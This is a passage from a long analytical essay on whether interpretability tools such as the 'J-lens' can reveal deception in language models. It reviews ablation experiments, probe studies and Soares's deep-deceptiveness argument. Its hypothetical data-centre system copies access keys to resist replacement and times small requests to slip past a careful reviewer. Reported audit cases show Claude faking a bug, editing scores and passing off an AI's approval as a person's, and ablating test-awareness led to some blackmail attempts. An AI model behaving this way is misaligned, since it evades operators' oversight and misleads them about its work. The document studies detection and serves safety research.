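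To test the J-space more broadly, Gurnee and colleagues removed its ten strongest directions at every token, across a range of layers. They left alone any word that was already among the ten most likely next tokens, so that Claude could still say what it was about to say. In the strongest version of this ablation, accuracy on two-hop questions fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. This partly answers the doubt about the 6%, because the rest of the network still failed when the researchers suppressed the J-space instead of holding it at a conflicting value.

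They then tested Claude on fourteen kinds of task. It did about as well as before at judging whether a review was positive, deciding whether a sentence was grammatical, picking the odd one out, finding an answer in a given text and answering multiple-choice questions. It did much worse at translation, summaries, analogies, trivia questions, simple ciphers and sonnets, and fell well below an intact Claude Haiku 4.5.

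The results only partly fit Anthropic's summary that Claude "lost its higher-order cognitive functions". Trivia questions and many multiple-choice questions often require only one remembered fact, yet only the trivia scores fell. The tasks Claude could still do mostly involve choosing an option or copying a phrase, while the tasks it did worse on require it to produce its own answer. Some of the damage might therefore be to Claude's ability to find words rather than its ability to think, even though the researchers left likely next words alone as a precaution.

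The results for school mathematics problems count against that explanation. The ablation did much less harm when Claude wrote out its working than when it had to answer directly, even though writing out the working required far more text. Suppose a data centre has 120 servers, a quarter of them are off, and each of the others uses 300 watts. Without writing, Claude has to hold 90 internally while it multiplies. If it writes "90 servers are running", it can use the written number in the next step. Gurnee and colleagues think that writing reduces the need to hold intermediate results in the J-space by dividing a problem into steps small enough for automatic processing.

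Ablation can also make a representation seem less important than it normally is. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) studies models that run their activations through the same layers several times. In one of them, Ouro, removing a concept during only the second loop never changed the answer, because later loops recomputed the concept. Removing ten directions at once did more lasting damage. He and Wu gave some of their networks a second route for the same information. Cutting off the workspace in those networks did little harm, but replacing its contents showed that the networks did use them. If a model can still do a task after ablation, it has another way to do it, but the task may still leave readable traces when nothing is ablated.

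The argument also risks being circular. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that independence from the J-space could define automatic processing in a language model. Flexible reasoning would then pass through the J-space by definition, but that wouldn't tell us whether a deceptive plan would be flexible. Gurnee and colleagues have no way to predict whether a given task will use the J-space.

### From two-hop questions to long plans

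It is tempting to extend the 6% to longer plans by multiplication. If every silent step had an independent 6% chance of working without the J-space, a plan with four such steps would succeed about once in 77,000 attempts:

0.06⁴ ≈ 0.000013

A deception with that many steps would then almost always leave a trace. But the 6% comes from five particular questions on which the remainder was enough, and isn't a chance that applies to every step. The remainder might be enough for those same questions every time, so a plan made entirely of steps like those could stay out of the J-space however long it was. The experiments give good reason to think such steps are uncommon among questions about facts, but little evidence of how common they are in the work of a data centre.

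Two-hop questions also differ from plans because they need only one unspoken concept, which usually has a one-word name, and Claude answers them within a single pass through its layers. The experiments closest to planning did find real planning, but the plan was about as simple, containing only one word. After a line ending in "night", Claude represented "fight" as the next rhyme before writing "Prepared to face the coming fight". When the researchers replaced the representation of "fight" with one of "light", Claude wrote "morning light" instead, so the planned ending influenced an earlier word.

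A longer plan wouldn't have to fit into the J-space all at once. Attention lets a model retrieve information from any earlier token, so it could work out part of a plan while reading the shift schedule and use it hundreds of tokens later. An inspector who read only the token where the model decided might see very little of the plan. Reading every token is practical with the J-lens, which needs just one matrix multiplication per layer, whereas natural-language autoencoders write hundreds of tokens to describe one activation.

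The J-space's limited capacity might also make it harder for a model to plan secretly while doing another task. Claude could hold two concepts in mind at the same token, but it had trouble solving a multi-step sum silently while keeping another concept active. A system that planned against its operators while solving a difficult cooling problem might do worse at one of them. This isn't a reliable safeguard for the data-centre system, because it writes plenty of routine text that uses little of the J-space.

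The lens may be better at finding what a model is about to say than what it intends to do much later. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) reports that the slopes used to build the lens are concentrated in effects on nearby tokens and at a few special positions. Gurnee and colleagues also computed their averages from passages of only 128 tokens, so they never directly measured effects on words further ahead. A plan for Monday could still be visible on Thursday if the system was already disposed to use words such as "replacement" or "keys". But the lens would be less likely to show a plan that had no effect on what the system might say in the near future.

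Many concepts in a plan also have no single-token name. The J-lens can show "photosynthesis" only as the fragment "phot", and its accuracy drops sharply as names get longer. Gurnee and colleagues partly solved this with a second lens built from the average activation just before each of about 12,700 common words. It worked about equally well for long and short words, but it sometimes shows the final answer too early. Someone also has to choose its vocabulary in advance, which could include "access key" and "audit log" but not a concept that nobody has named.

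### Who is doing what to whom

A reader can't tell from a list of words, however complete, whether a system is hiding a change from its operator or the operator is hiding one from the system. Gurnee and colleagues left open whether the J-space contains this information.

Dawlah and colleagues tested whether the J-space represents who has which role in a sentence, using pairs such as a doctor and a nurse. They put each person in both roles, at both positions in the sentence and in several grammatical constructions, so that the effects of word order and construction would cancel out. They then trained probes on three open models to identify each person's role. The probes were right about 98% of the time when given the full activation at the end of a sentence, but 57% to 59% of the time when given only the J-space part, where guessing would give 50%. Probes given an equally large set of random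 directions did slightly better, at 59% to 64%. The J-space results were still worse with more flexible probes.

The models clearly represent roles, then, but mostly where the J-lens can't read them. A separate probe for roles may not fill that gap. When Dawlah and colleagues trained probes on some pairs of people and tested them on another, even the probes with access to the full activation did badly. They were right only 59% to 64% of the time at the word for the person, and about 28% of the time at the end of the sentence. A probe trained on doctors and nurses might therefore fail on operators and AI systems.

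Another of their tests suggests that the J-space has something to do with roles in at least one model. In the only one of the three models trained to follow instructions, removing the ten strongest J-lens directions at the word for a person lowered accuracy on questions about roles from 99% to 74%, while removing random directions had almost no effect. The other two models showed no damage specific to roles. Dawlah and colleagues also tried, without success, to change a model's understanding of roles by pushing its activations in particular directions. However, their editing method had failed a check on all three models, so the edits may have been too weak. Each edit also changed only one layer at a time, whereas Gurnee and colleagues removed directions across a range of layers.

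Longer descriptions might recover some of the missing structure. Gurnee and colleagues trained another tool, the oracle lens, to describe an activation in short phrases instead of single words. When Claude read faulty code, the oracle lens produced phrases about deleting keys while looping over them, which was the fault. This suggests that relations between concepts are partly readable, though Gurnee and colleagues showed this only with examples. The tool also takes much more computation to run, and on average it accounted for 31% of the variance in a rescaled version of the activations.

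### Does a long plan have to be written down?

Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and inspectors can look for plans there too. The argument that complicated plans must appear in this chain of thought is similar, but it depends on how many steps a model can take in a row without writing them down.

A standard transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can compute in sequence before writing a token. Looking back at earlier tokens doesn't add steps, because each layer can use only what earlier layers have already computed there. The model gets more steps only by writing a token, which it then processes from the first layer onwards. Any chain of reasoning that needs more steps than the layers allow must therefore continue through text.

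A sum gives some idea of how much a model can do without writing out its steps. Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.5 for (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 with no written working. The first intermediate result, 21, reached the top of the readout about 71% of the way through the layers. The second, 42, followed about 8 percentage points later, and the answer, 49, came in the last few layers. At that rate, the model would have room for only three or four steps after the first result. This is a very rough estimate from one sum, and models probably do some kinds of work in parallel, but it suggests why a problem with dozens of dependent steps would need written working.

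The two arguments support each other. A plan too long for the model to complete silently has to appear in the text, and a shorter one may still have to pass through the J-space. The mathematics scores show that writing can take over some of the J-space's work, so inspectors need to read both. A J-space with no visible planning is less reassuring if nobody has read what the model wrote.

Neither argument guarantees that inspectors will understand what they find. Written steps have to be useful to the model that reads them back, but they don't have to include all its reasons. The data-centre system could write "move the keys before Monday" because of a security update or because it is due to be replaced. It could also work out the reason without writing it down, if that took only a step or two, and write only the practical steps.

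Looped models also remove the limit on silent steps, because they can repeat their layers without writing anything in between. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* finds that removing a key concept from the J-space changed the answers of two such models in 29% and 39% of cases, compared with 28% for an ordinary transformer. Removing an unrelated word changed no answers. The J-lens therefore still detects something these models use, but the argument that long reasoning must be written down does not apply to them.

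Other models pass vectors to themselves where they would otherwise write words. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) applies the J-lens to a chess model with these "latent thoughts". In one of its layers, the lens identified the piece the model would move next about 94% of the time, but it found nothing comparable in the latent thoughts. They didn't vary with the position on the board, so they contained no specific plan, and the model was working out its moves elsewhere.

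That conclusion is convincing because the lens worked on the model's ordinary text and because the researchers also compared the vectors directly, without the lens. An inspector who finds nothing in the data-centre system needs similar checks. But the lens couldn't read the word "rook", which takes several tokens, and the researchers didn't try to read squares or complete moves, so they could tell that the model was about to move a knight but not where.

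### Practised misbehaviour

Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that monitoring the J-space is enough, or that every sophisticated plan must appear there. One of their reasons is that the lens has a limited vocabulary. Another is that a harmful behaviour might become automatic if training reinforced it often enough, much as Claude can break lines at the right width with no numbers in its J-space.

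Suppose training rewards the data-centre system when operators read its morning report and ask no questions. At first, the system might represent that mentioning a change would prompt questions, and leave it out for that reason. After thousands of mornings, it could learn to leave out certain changes directly, without representing the reason. Operators who inspected its J-space early in training might find "questions" and "avoid", but later they might find only the ordinary concepts involved in writing a report.

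This is possible but hasn't been observed. The experiments on automatic processing compare different tasks rather than following one behaviour as it becomes more practised. Some models that researchers trained to misbehave still had words connected with deception in their J-space, so training doesn't always remove the trace.

Asking a system about a practised omission might make it readable again, as asking Claude about the length of a line did for the length. But Claude was using the length to decide where to break the line, so it had a number to report. If the omission has become a reflex, the system may no longer represent any reason for it. Asking about the missing change could then reveal the change without showing why the report left it out.

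A reflex learned on ordinary mornings may not work when the operators change the form of the report or start comparing it with another record. To adapt, the system would have to combine new information in a way that training hadn't prepared it for, and that kind of work seems to need the J-space. The operators could therefore learn more by inspecting the system just after such a change than on another ordinary morning.

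For the same reason, finding nothing suspicious in the J-space should be stronger evidence against a takeover plan than against routine deception. Copying the access keys to prevent a replacement would be a new problem with several steps that depend on each other, unless training has included many similar situations. Writing a misleading report could be as familiar to the system as writing an honest one.

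## Which kinds of deception could leave no readable sign?

If copying the access keys is a new problem for the data-centre system, it probably has to use the J-space to work out how. But the J-space contains no sign of the plan until the system starts planning. A reading that finds nothing suspicious can also miss a deception whose steps all look innocent, a falsehood the system believes, and a plan whose concepts are readable but whose meaning is not. It can miss these in addition to habits that training has made automatic and concepts that people lack.

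### No plan exists yet

The data-centre system might have no plan when the operators inspect it on Wednesday but be disposed to form one on Friday. Suppose it tends to protect jobs it has started and to look for ways around anything that would interrupt them. On Friday, while it is running a month-long job, the operators announce that they will replace it on Monday, and one of them leaves an administrator's session open. The system then works out that it could use the session to copy the keys.

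The inference fails because it assumes that what Wednesday's accurate reading found will still hold in a new situation.

The operators could create the new situation themselves, by announcing a false replacement date and leaving a fake session open, then reading the system's activations as it responds. But they might not produce the circumstances that trigger the plan. Suppose the plan forms only when certain yes-or-no facts line up, and each simulation sets every fact at random. If three facts have to line up, each simulation has a one in eight chance of triggering the plan, and 100 simulations would almost certainly trigger it at least once. If ten facts have to line up, the chance over 100 simulations falls to about 9%, and with twenty it falls to about 0.01%. These figures assume that the operators thought to vary all the relevant facts. Theoretical results also show that nobody can find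 some hidden behaviours even with full access to a network's weights.

A simulation also works only if the system responds as it would in a real situation. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that words such as "fake" and "fictional" sometimes appeared in Claude's J-space during safety tests. When the researchers removed these representations, Claude could show malicious tendencies that it had otherwise concealed. Operators can therefore discard a simulation if they see that the system has recognised it, or suppress the recognition and run the simulation again. Seeing no such words is weaker evidence that the simulation was convincing, because the lens might have missed them. The most important situations are also hard to fake. For example, a system that reads a fake announcement of its replacement may check the staff calendar and purchase orders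 and notice that something is missing.

Some dispositions leave a trace even when nothing triggers them. In models trained to misbehave, Gurnee and colleagues found signs of the disposition in the J-space at the start of responses to ordinary prompts. For example, the J-space of a model disposed to write malicious code contained "secretly" and "trick". But these models got their dispositions from training on the misbehaviour itself, whereas the data-centre system's disposition consists of a preference for finishing jobs and a general ability to solve problems. The system uses both every day, so neither would look unusual on Wednesday.

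The operators could also run the J-lens constantly, since it takes little compute. They then wouldn't have to predict on Wednesday what the system will think on Friday, but they would still have to react before it acts. Copying a few keys might take seconds, so an inspector who reads Friday's activations on Monday would be too late. An automatic check that blocks access to the keys might work.

Simulations can provide good evidence about events that people can foresee and stage, such as an announced replacement. For other events, operators have to rely on catching the plan as it forms, which they can do only if at least one of its steps looks suspicious.

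### A deception made of innocent steps

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI risk research group, argues that a capable AI could deceive people by combining methods that are each useful and harmless, a problem known as deep deceptiveness. In his example, an AI designs experiments for people to carry out in a biology laboratory. It has learned in training to shut down deceptive thoughts and the thoughts that lead to them, so it can't think directly about people reviewing its instructions.

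The AI prepares an unusually long set of instructions and checks what might go wrong. It notices that the delay before the laboratory starts work on instructions grows faster than their length. During these delays, people read the instructions and decide whether to reject them. The AI has no memory of any rejections, because its developers kept interrupted runs out of its training. It extrapolates from the delays it knows about and estimates a more than 1% chance that the new instructions will lock up the laboratory for 200 years.

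Avoiding such a disaster seems worth some effort, so the AI studies which instructions cause delays. It finds that delays depend on an instruction's length and novelty, and that they also correlate with the kind of questions the operators ask that day. Its thinking then stalls, because any further thought about the operators resembles deception and is shut down.

A monitoring process in the AI detects the stall but not the reason for it. It translates the problem into an abstract graph and searches for a path to a goal, a method that has worked on other hard problems. The AI uses the same format for strategy games and for routing data through networks. Some points in the graph represent operators, and the weights on the links represent how carefully each operator tends to check. The search finds a solution, which is to wait for a particular weekday and send about a dozen much smaller requests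 first.

The AI has now found a way around human review. The mechanism that blocks deceptive thoughts didn't intervene, because it had never had to work on graphs. Extending it to them might have damaged the AI's ability to play games or route data. Soares concludes that an AI's deceptiveness comes from a fact about the world, which is that deceiving people would help it achieve its aims. A good general problem-solver tends to discover useful facts, including this one. An AI can be trained to avoid obviously deceptive thoughts with little loss of ability, but training it not to combine useful methods in new ways would make it far less capable.

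The data-centre system might do something similar when its changes need approval. It learns that large changes take longest to approve, especially when one careful engineer is on duty. It treats this as a scheduling problem, so it splits a large change into twelve small ones and submits them on Thursday evenings, when that engineer is away. The operators approve each one within a minute. Together, the changes give an automated account control of the backup power.

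An inspector might see "batch", "delay" and "Thursday" in the J-space, but the system uses the same concepts for honest scheduling. The inference fails here because the inspector can't distinguish this trace from ordinary work. People have lost control of the backup power, but it is less clear whether the system deceived them. It chose Thursdays because people approve things quickly then, and it may not have represented what they would believe.

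Soares calls his story fanciful and expects the thoughts of real AIs to be stranger. He argues that an AI using other methods would have some other weakness. Mark Xu of ARC asked why the AI would resort to an abstract graph instead of something more mundane, and Soares agreed that the question was fair.

The story also depends on training that has removed the AI's thoughts about review. If developers only read a system's thoughts and never train against what they find, the system would probably still represent review explicitly, because review predicts the delays better than length and weekday do. The graph also represents the operators, so a tool that could read the format would find them. The story is therefore a stronger objection to training away suspicious thoughts than to reading them. It still shows that a detector built for one way of representing a problem may fail when the AI switches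 to another.

Steven Byrnes replied that the AI in the story uses its intelligence only to complete its task. If it also had an explicit desire to be honest, it would use that intelligence to look for deception hidden in its own plans too. Another commenter compared this with a business whose managers refuse to break certain rules. If someone suggested searching a graph of possible actions and hiring contractors to carry out whatever the search recommended, managers who cared about the rules would recognise this as a way around them and would want to check what the contractors were going to do.

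A critic of Byrnes's reply doubted that training could produce such a desire. Punishing recognised examples of deception might produce only reflexes, and an AI that understood those reflexes might treat them as obstacles. Deception also takes so many forms that examples may not convey the general idea. Byrnes agreed that nobody knows how to instil the desire reliably, but didn't think failure was inevitable. Even if he is right, his reply is about making deception less common, and a system that lacked the desire would be just as hard to catch.

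An inspector would learn more from checking the finished plan than from checking the thoughts that led to it. One commenter suggested feeding an AI's output back into it and reading whether it recognises a deception there. However the data-centre system arrived at its twelve requests, the operators could show it all of them together and read what it expects the approving engineers to understand about them.

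Checking finished plans works only if the system hasn't learned to write plans that fool the check, and if the check reads the representations the system uses to make decisions. An AI that can't think about human review might not recognise that it had evaded review, so a different model might have to do the checking. Someone also has to know which requests belong together, which is easy for twelve requests made on one evening but much harder for 200 made over a year among thousands of others. The check therefore works well for short, self-contained plans but poorly for slow changes.

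### Falsehoods that the system believes

Checking a plan by what the system expects to happen also fails if those expectations are wrong. Meta built an AI called CICERO to play Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances privately and then reveal their moves all at once, so they can break their promises. In an online debate about interpretability, one participant claimed that CICERO never lies about its intentions, but betrays other players when those intentions change. If so, an inspector who compared its promises with its plans at the time would find that they matched, even for promises it later broke.

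The claim is disputed. Park and colleagues concluded that CICERO sometimes planned a betrayal before making the promise. CICERO's sincerity is hard to assess because a planning component chooses the moves and a separate language model writes the messages. Another participant in the debate compared the language model to a press secretary who knows the current plan but not the alternatives under consideration. If the planning component was already evaluating a betrayal, good tools might find it there, but an inspector who read only the language model would miss it.

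The data-centre system could make a sincere false promise without any such division. Suppose it tells the operators on Friday that it will hand over the access keys on Monday, and predicts that it will. On Monday it notices that a job would be lost, reconsiders and keeps the keys. The same thing happens at every handover. Training could encourage this if operators reward confident assurances and punish statements that contradict what the system believes. A false belief about its own future behaviour would let the system give confident assurances without contradicting its beliefs.

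People do something similar when they deceive themselves, and philosophers disagree about how. On one view, self-deception resembles deceiving someone else, so self-deceivers know the truth and make themselves believe something different. But then they would have to hold contradictory beliefs and fall for a trick they know about. Donald Davidson answered that parts of the mind can be separated enough to keep the conflicting beliefs apart. Alfred Mele argued that self-deception usually requires neither an intention to deceive oneself nor a hidden true belief. Wanting something to be true can be enough, because it affects which evidence people notice and how they weigh it.

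If the system worked as Davidson describes, it would represent somewhere that it was going to keep the keys. Inspectors could look for a conflict between that representation and the promise, though the representation might be in the unreadable part. If the system worked as Mele describes, there would be no accurate prediction to find, and the only sign would be a bias in how it reached its false prediction.

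On the standard account, a system that sincerely but mistakenly believes its own promise isn't deceiving anyone. A reading that found no deception would be correct, but the operators would still be wrong to rely on the promise. On Park and colleagues' broader definition, such promises could count as deception, so deception would not have to leave a readable trace. It seems better to call this deception only if something in the system maintains its false belief because of the effect on the operators. Otherwise, the system is making errors that favour itself, which can be just as dangerous.

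The operators can test for this without reading the system, by comparing its predictions about itself with what it does. Suppose it makes 20 mistaken predictions about handovers, and in 18 of them it ends up with more control than it predicted. If mistakes in either direction were equally likely, 18 or more would favour the system in only about one in 5,000 such sets of 20. The operators should then stop trusting its assurances, although the cause might be innocent, such as a tendency to underestimate how long jobs take.

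Collecting mistaken predictions works well for things that happen often, but nobody can collect 20 of them about whether the system will take over the building. Training may also correct false beliefs that make the system worse at its job while leaving a false belief about a situation that has never arisen.

One participant in the CICERO debate expected unintentional deception to become rarer as AIs get better at predicting themselves. An AI that still benefited from misleading people would then have to do it knowingly, which would be worse behaviour but easier to detect, because its statements would no longer match its beliefs.

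### The right words without the relations

Even when a system does represent a deception, an inspector may not be able to tell what role it has in the plan. Suppose "operator", "deceive" and "prevent" are all active in the data-centre system while it handles a contractor's request for access. The same list fits several situations:

| What the system represents | What the operators should do |
|---|---|
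| It will deceive the operator to prevent its replacement | Stop the system |
| It will prevent the contractor from deceiving the operator | Let it continue |
| It expects the operator to prevent a deception by the contractor | Let it continue |
| It is quoting a manual on how operators can prevent people from deceiving them | Let it continue |

Accurate readings can include the word "deceive" without showing who deceives whom. If the system is one of three parties, even the single pattern "A prevents B from deceiving C" has six versions, and the system is the deceiver in only two of them. The premise that a trace of deception must be distinguishable from honest work therefore fails here.

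Operators who treat every such list as an alarm will investigate the system whenever it does its security work properly, but if they learn to ignore the lists, they will also ignore one that reflects real deception. Neel Nanda, whose commentary on the J-space was published by Anthropic, expects the J-lens to produce many false positives, some from errors in the method and some from people misinterpreting it. He also doesn't expect it to reliably flag everything important, but he still considers it useful for suggesting what to investigate.

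Sparse autoencoders have a related problem. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) examines how the set of active features changes when researchers change the meaning of a text in controlled ways. The sets combined neatly in a toy model with artificial inputs, but in natural text the changes in them didn't match the changes in meaning as people understand them. An inspector therefore can't assume that the size of a change in the set of active features reflects the size of the change in what the model represents.

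An inspector could know who was doing what to whom and still not know whether the system feared an outcome or was aiming for it. Williams and colleagues think it is important to find out whether and how AI models represent this difference, but few researchers have studied it.

Some concealment is also legitimate. Williams and colleagues imagine three mechanisms in a model. One hides dangerous abilities from regulators, another withholds the home addresses of public figures, and the third withholds a possible diagnosis from someone with chest pain and directs them to emergency care. A detector might flag all three as deceptive, although only the first should be removed. The data-centre system should likewise refuse to tell a visitor where the spare keys are, and an inspector might read "withhold", "keys" and "person" as it refuses.

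The best reason for optimism is that the system has to represent these relations to act on them. For example, it can't protect the right person from the right deception without distinguishing the two. Probes on the full activation could identify people's roles in the sentences the probes were trained on, even though the J-space part revealed little about those roles. Tools that write sentences can also express relations, but sometimes invent them.

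The operators could also find out by replaying the contractor's request on a copy of the system while suppressing the representation of "deceive". If the copy stops warning the operator about the contractor, the concept was probably part of a defence. If it discloses something that the original left out, the concept was probably part of a deception. Suppressing a concept can disrupt other processing, so the operators would need to compare the result with that of suppressing an unrelated concept. This test could settle many cases where the reading has already raised suspicion, but the operators couldn't run it on every list the system produces.

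### Which cases threaten the inference most?

No experiment compares these cases directly, so any ranking is a judgement. For each group of models, 1 marks the greatest threat to the inference:

| Case | Present models | More capable models |
|---|---|---|
| Readable concepts without relations | 1 | 4 |
| No plan yet | 2 | 2 |
| Sincere false belief | 3 | 3 |
| Innocent steps | 4 | 1 |

Missing relations are the greatest threat for current models because they affect almost every list of concepts that today's tools produce. The information seems to be in the activations, and better tools could extract it, so missing relations should matter less later unless more capable models represent relations in forms that are harder to read.

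A disposition to deceive without a present plan is a serious problem for both groups. Current models already recognise some tests, and more capable ones will probably recognise more. They could also form and carry out a plan faster once an opportunity arose, leaving less time to catch it through constant reading.

Sincere false beliefs already matter because language models often predict their own behaviour badly. Better self-knowledge should reduce the problem, unless training keeps rewarding assurances people like to hear. Operators can at least check the system's record on routine promises.

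Deception built from innocent steps depends most on capability, because it requires a system to combine methods in ways nobody anticipated. Present models can already combine methods they learned separately, so a system capable of this deception would differ from them only in degree. This kind of deception becomes the greatest threat because an inspector could read every step correctly as it happened and still not recognise that together the steps amounted to deception.

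## What have tests on models known to deceive shown?

Researchers can measure how often a reading misses deception by testing it on models they know to be deceptive. Suppose they train 50 copies of the data-centre system to hide changes from the operators, leave another 50 honest, and give all 100 to inspectors who don't know which are which. If the inspectors flag 40 of the deceptive copies and 5 of the honest ones, the miss rate is 20% and the false-alarm rate is 10%. The false-alarm rate matters too, because inspectors could avoid missing any deceptive copies by flagging every copy.

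The test has to be blind, because inspectors who knew what the copies were hiding could search for the right words. The researchers also have to report the copies the inspectors missed, not only the ones they caught. Most published tests fail at least one of these requirements, and in many it is unclear whether the model was deceiving anyone.

### Thoughts of blackmail without blackmail

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a scenario in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 has access to a company's email. The emails reveal that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut Claude down that day. Before Claude had written anything, the researchers applied the J-lens, which lists words a model is poised to say. "Leverage" and "scandal" appeared as Claude read about the affair, and "threat" and "survival" as it read about the shutdown. Just before it began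 to answer, the list included "leverage", "threatening" and "murder".

Claude did not attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs, 30 on each of six versions of the scenario. An inspector who took those words as evidence that Claude intended blackmail would have been wrong. Claude also has to represent blackmail to decide against it, or to recognize that the scenario was designed to elicit it.

The lens had also shown words such as "fake" and "fictional". Gurnee and colleagues chose 28 such words and word fragments and removed their directions from Claude's activations at every token. The share of runs in which Claude wrote that it was being tested fell from 71% to 3%, and it now attempted blackmail in 13 of the 180 runs. Its good behaviour had therefore rested partly on the belief that the situation wasn't real, but in the large majority of runs it still refused, on the grounds that blackmail is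 wrong. If the data-centre system behaves well when operators stage its replacement, they need to know whether it believed the replacement was real.

In this experiment, even a complete reading of Claude's activations just before it answered could have shown that blackmail was possible but not which runs of the same version would include an attempt. Claude read the same text in all 30 runs of each version, so its activations at that point were identical across those runs. The runs diverged because a model picks each word partly at random. To tell them apart, inspectors would have had to keep reading the activations as Claude wrote.

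### Readings from audits before release

Gurnee and colleagues applied the J-lens to four transcripts from Anthropic's pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. In one, Claude failed to find a bug in some software, so it decided to invent one and present it as a discovery. The J-lens showed "panic" at the comma where Claude changed course and "fake" at the word "add", before Claude had written any word connected with deception. In another, Claude was supposed to improve a system's performance but edited the file of scores instead, and "manipulation" appeared as it typed the false numbers. In the other two, "secret" appeared when Claude silently replaced a tool's wrong result with the right one, and "fraud" appeared when it passed off a subordinate AI's approval as a person's.

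Opus 4.6 is a commercial model, so these cases resemble natural deception more closely than a model organism's behaviour does. However, the evidence that Claude deceived anyone comes from what it wrote and did. The readings add information about when it changed course and how it represented what it was doing. Four chosen examples can't show how often Claude deceived people without such words appearing in the readings, or how often the words appeared when it was honest.

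A J-lens reading can also change how people interpret a transcript. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.5, an AI auditor returned made-up search results in which Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. Claude left this out of its answer and described progress in interpretability that it had invented. Someone reading only the transcript might conclude that Claude was covering up bad news about its developer. The J-lens showed "fake" and "injection", which suggests that Claude thought the results were a trick. That would explain why it left them out, though it still shouldn't have invented the progress.

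Gurnee and colleagues claim that the lens often makes silent strategic reasoning visible in the cases they examined, and that it can help screen models for misbehaviour introduced by training. Both claims are about finding problems, and the researchers don't present a reading without suspicious words as evidence that a model is safe to release.

### Models trained to misbehave

Model organisms allow a fairer comparison, because researchers can take the same readings from a version without the flaw. One of the organisms that Gurnee and colleagues examined had learned to cheat on programming tasks. It was trained first on invented documents describing ways to cheat, then on real programming tasks, where it learned to cheat often and began to misbehave in other ways too. Later safety training improved its behaviour in conversation, but it still misbehaved when working as a programming agent.

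The researchers gave the model at each stage 40 ordinary programming requests, made every answer begin with "I", and counted how often words such as "fake", "secretly" and "trick" appeared among the top ten at that point. Essentially none appeared in a baseline model without the documents or the practice. Many appeared at all three later stages, even when the request mentioned no test that the model could cheat on.

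The words were already common after the model had read the documents but before it had practised cheating. Some of the signal may therefore come from having read about cheating rather than from a disposition to cheat, although practice did strengthen the signal. The lens showed no signal at any stage on requests unrelated to programming, so an inspector who tested the model only in conversation would have missed that it cheats on programming tasks.

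Another organism had learned that the systems used to score its answers in training had biases, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. It catered to these biases and concealed that it was doing so. "Reward" and "bias" appeared among its top 25 words even when the request was to multiply 17 by 23. Neither word appeared in the baseline model on any request, and the older logit lens found neither word in the organism.

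The baselines make these results more convincing than the examples from Opus 4.6, but the tests weren't blind. The researchers knew what each model was hiding and chose which words to count. An inspector who saw "reward" and "bias" in a list with "chat" and "assistant" might not have guessed what they meant. In Anthropic's audit with natural-language autoencoders, which was closer to a blind test, the AI auditor had to work out the hidden motive itself and usually failed.

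### Probes for deception

Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, published an influential deception probe in 2025. To train it, the researchers told a model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person, then had it state a simple fact, such as that the blue whale is the largest mammal. The probe learned to predict from the activations which instruction the model had received. The researchers left out the last few tokens of each statement so that the probe wouldn't simply learn whether the statement was true.

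Apollo reported that its probe caught at least 96% of deceptive responses with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Cooney, Africa and Irving (*Did you lie?*, 2026) repeated the work at the UK's AI Security Institute and found a mistake in the code that set the alarm threshold. With the mistake corrected, the probe caught 73.2% of deceptive responses.

The probe also does much worse on some kinds of deception than others. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, trained a probe with Apollo's instructions on a small Gemma model and tested it on ten datasets. Its average AUROC was 0.689, where 0.5 is chance. On a dataset where the model was pressured to contradict facts it knew, the AUROC was 0.374, so the probe usually rated honest responses as more deceptive than deceptive ones. Such probes have also flagged fiction and role play.

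When Natarajan and colleagues trained a new probe for each dataset, using examples from it, the probes scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. The activations therefore differ between deceptive and honest responses, though the difference may partly reflect peculiarities of each dataset. It is harder to know what to look for before seeing examples. Choosing the best training instruction for each dataset raised the average score to 0.797, but the researchers chose after seeing the results. The data-centre operators would have to choose without knowing how the system might deceive them.

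Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Act*, also found that no single direction contains all the information about deception. They found a direction that separated deceptive arguments from honest ones, removed it, and repeated the search. They found about 20 such directions in one small model and nearly 100 in two larger ones. These could correspond to different kinds of deception, or one distinction could be spread over many directions.

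### The same words, true or false

Liars' Bench, a collection of 72,863 lies and honest responses from four open models, makes it harder to detect a lie from its wording. In one of its datasets, models deny knowing the answer to a hazardous question when earlier checks showed that they know it, so a lie can be word for word the same as an honest "I do not know the answer."

Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) report in *The Geometry of Lies* that the benchmark's standard probe had an AUROC of only 0.12 on these denials by Llama 3.3 70B. A probe trained the same way on the middle layer scored 0.936, but it caught none of the 139 lies when its threshold was set to flag 1% of answers to ordinary requests.

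A probe can rank lies above honest answers from the same dataset and still miss every lie if its threshold is set using ordinary answers. Suppose every lie about hazardous knowledge scores 3 and every honest answer in that dataset scores 1, but 1% of ordinary answers score above 5. The AUROC is perfect, but a threshold of 5, chosen to allow 1% false alarms on ordinary answers, catches none of the lies. Setting a separate threshold for each dataset avoids this problem but requires honest answers comparable to the lies. When Al Zami and colleagues did this, allowing 1% false alarms, none of the six detectors they compared caught more than 47% of the lies on any model.

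Even a detector that scores well on these denials may mostly be recognizing denials rather than lies. Of Llama's 139 lies, 125 were denials of knowledge, while most of its honest answers were not. Checking only whether a reply denied knowledge, without reading activations, would have given an AUROC of 0.916. Al Zami and colleagues therefore compared 78 lies and 112 honest answers that all used the same sentence. On these, detectors built by contrasting deceptive and honest role play scored between 0.71 and 0.72, within the range that random directions reached.

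Researchers built a detector of whether the model knew the answer to a question, and it scored 0.793. They used 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, all written by Claude Opus, put the same denial after each one and compared the model's activations. The method also worked on a Mistral model, worked narrowly on Qwen and failed on Gemma, where there were only 34 lies to test. Because the lies and honest answers followed different questions, the detector may partly have picked up differences between the questions. Still, the result suggests that inspectors may do better to read what a model knows and compare it with what the model says than to look for a general sign of deception.

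### Were the models lying?

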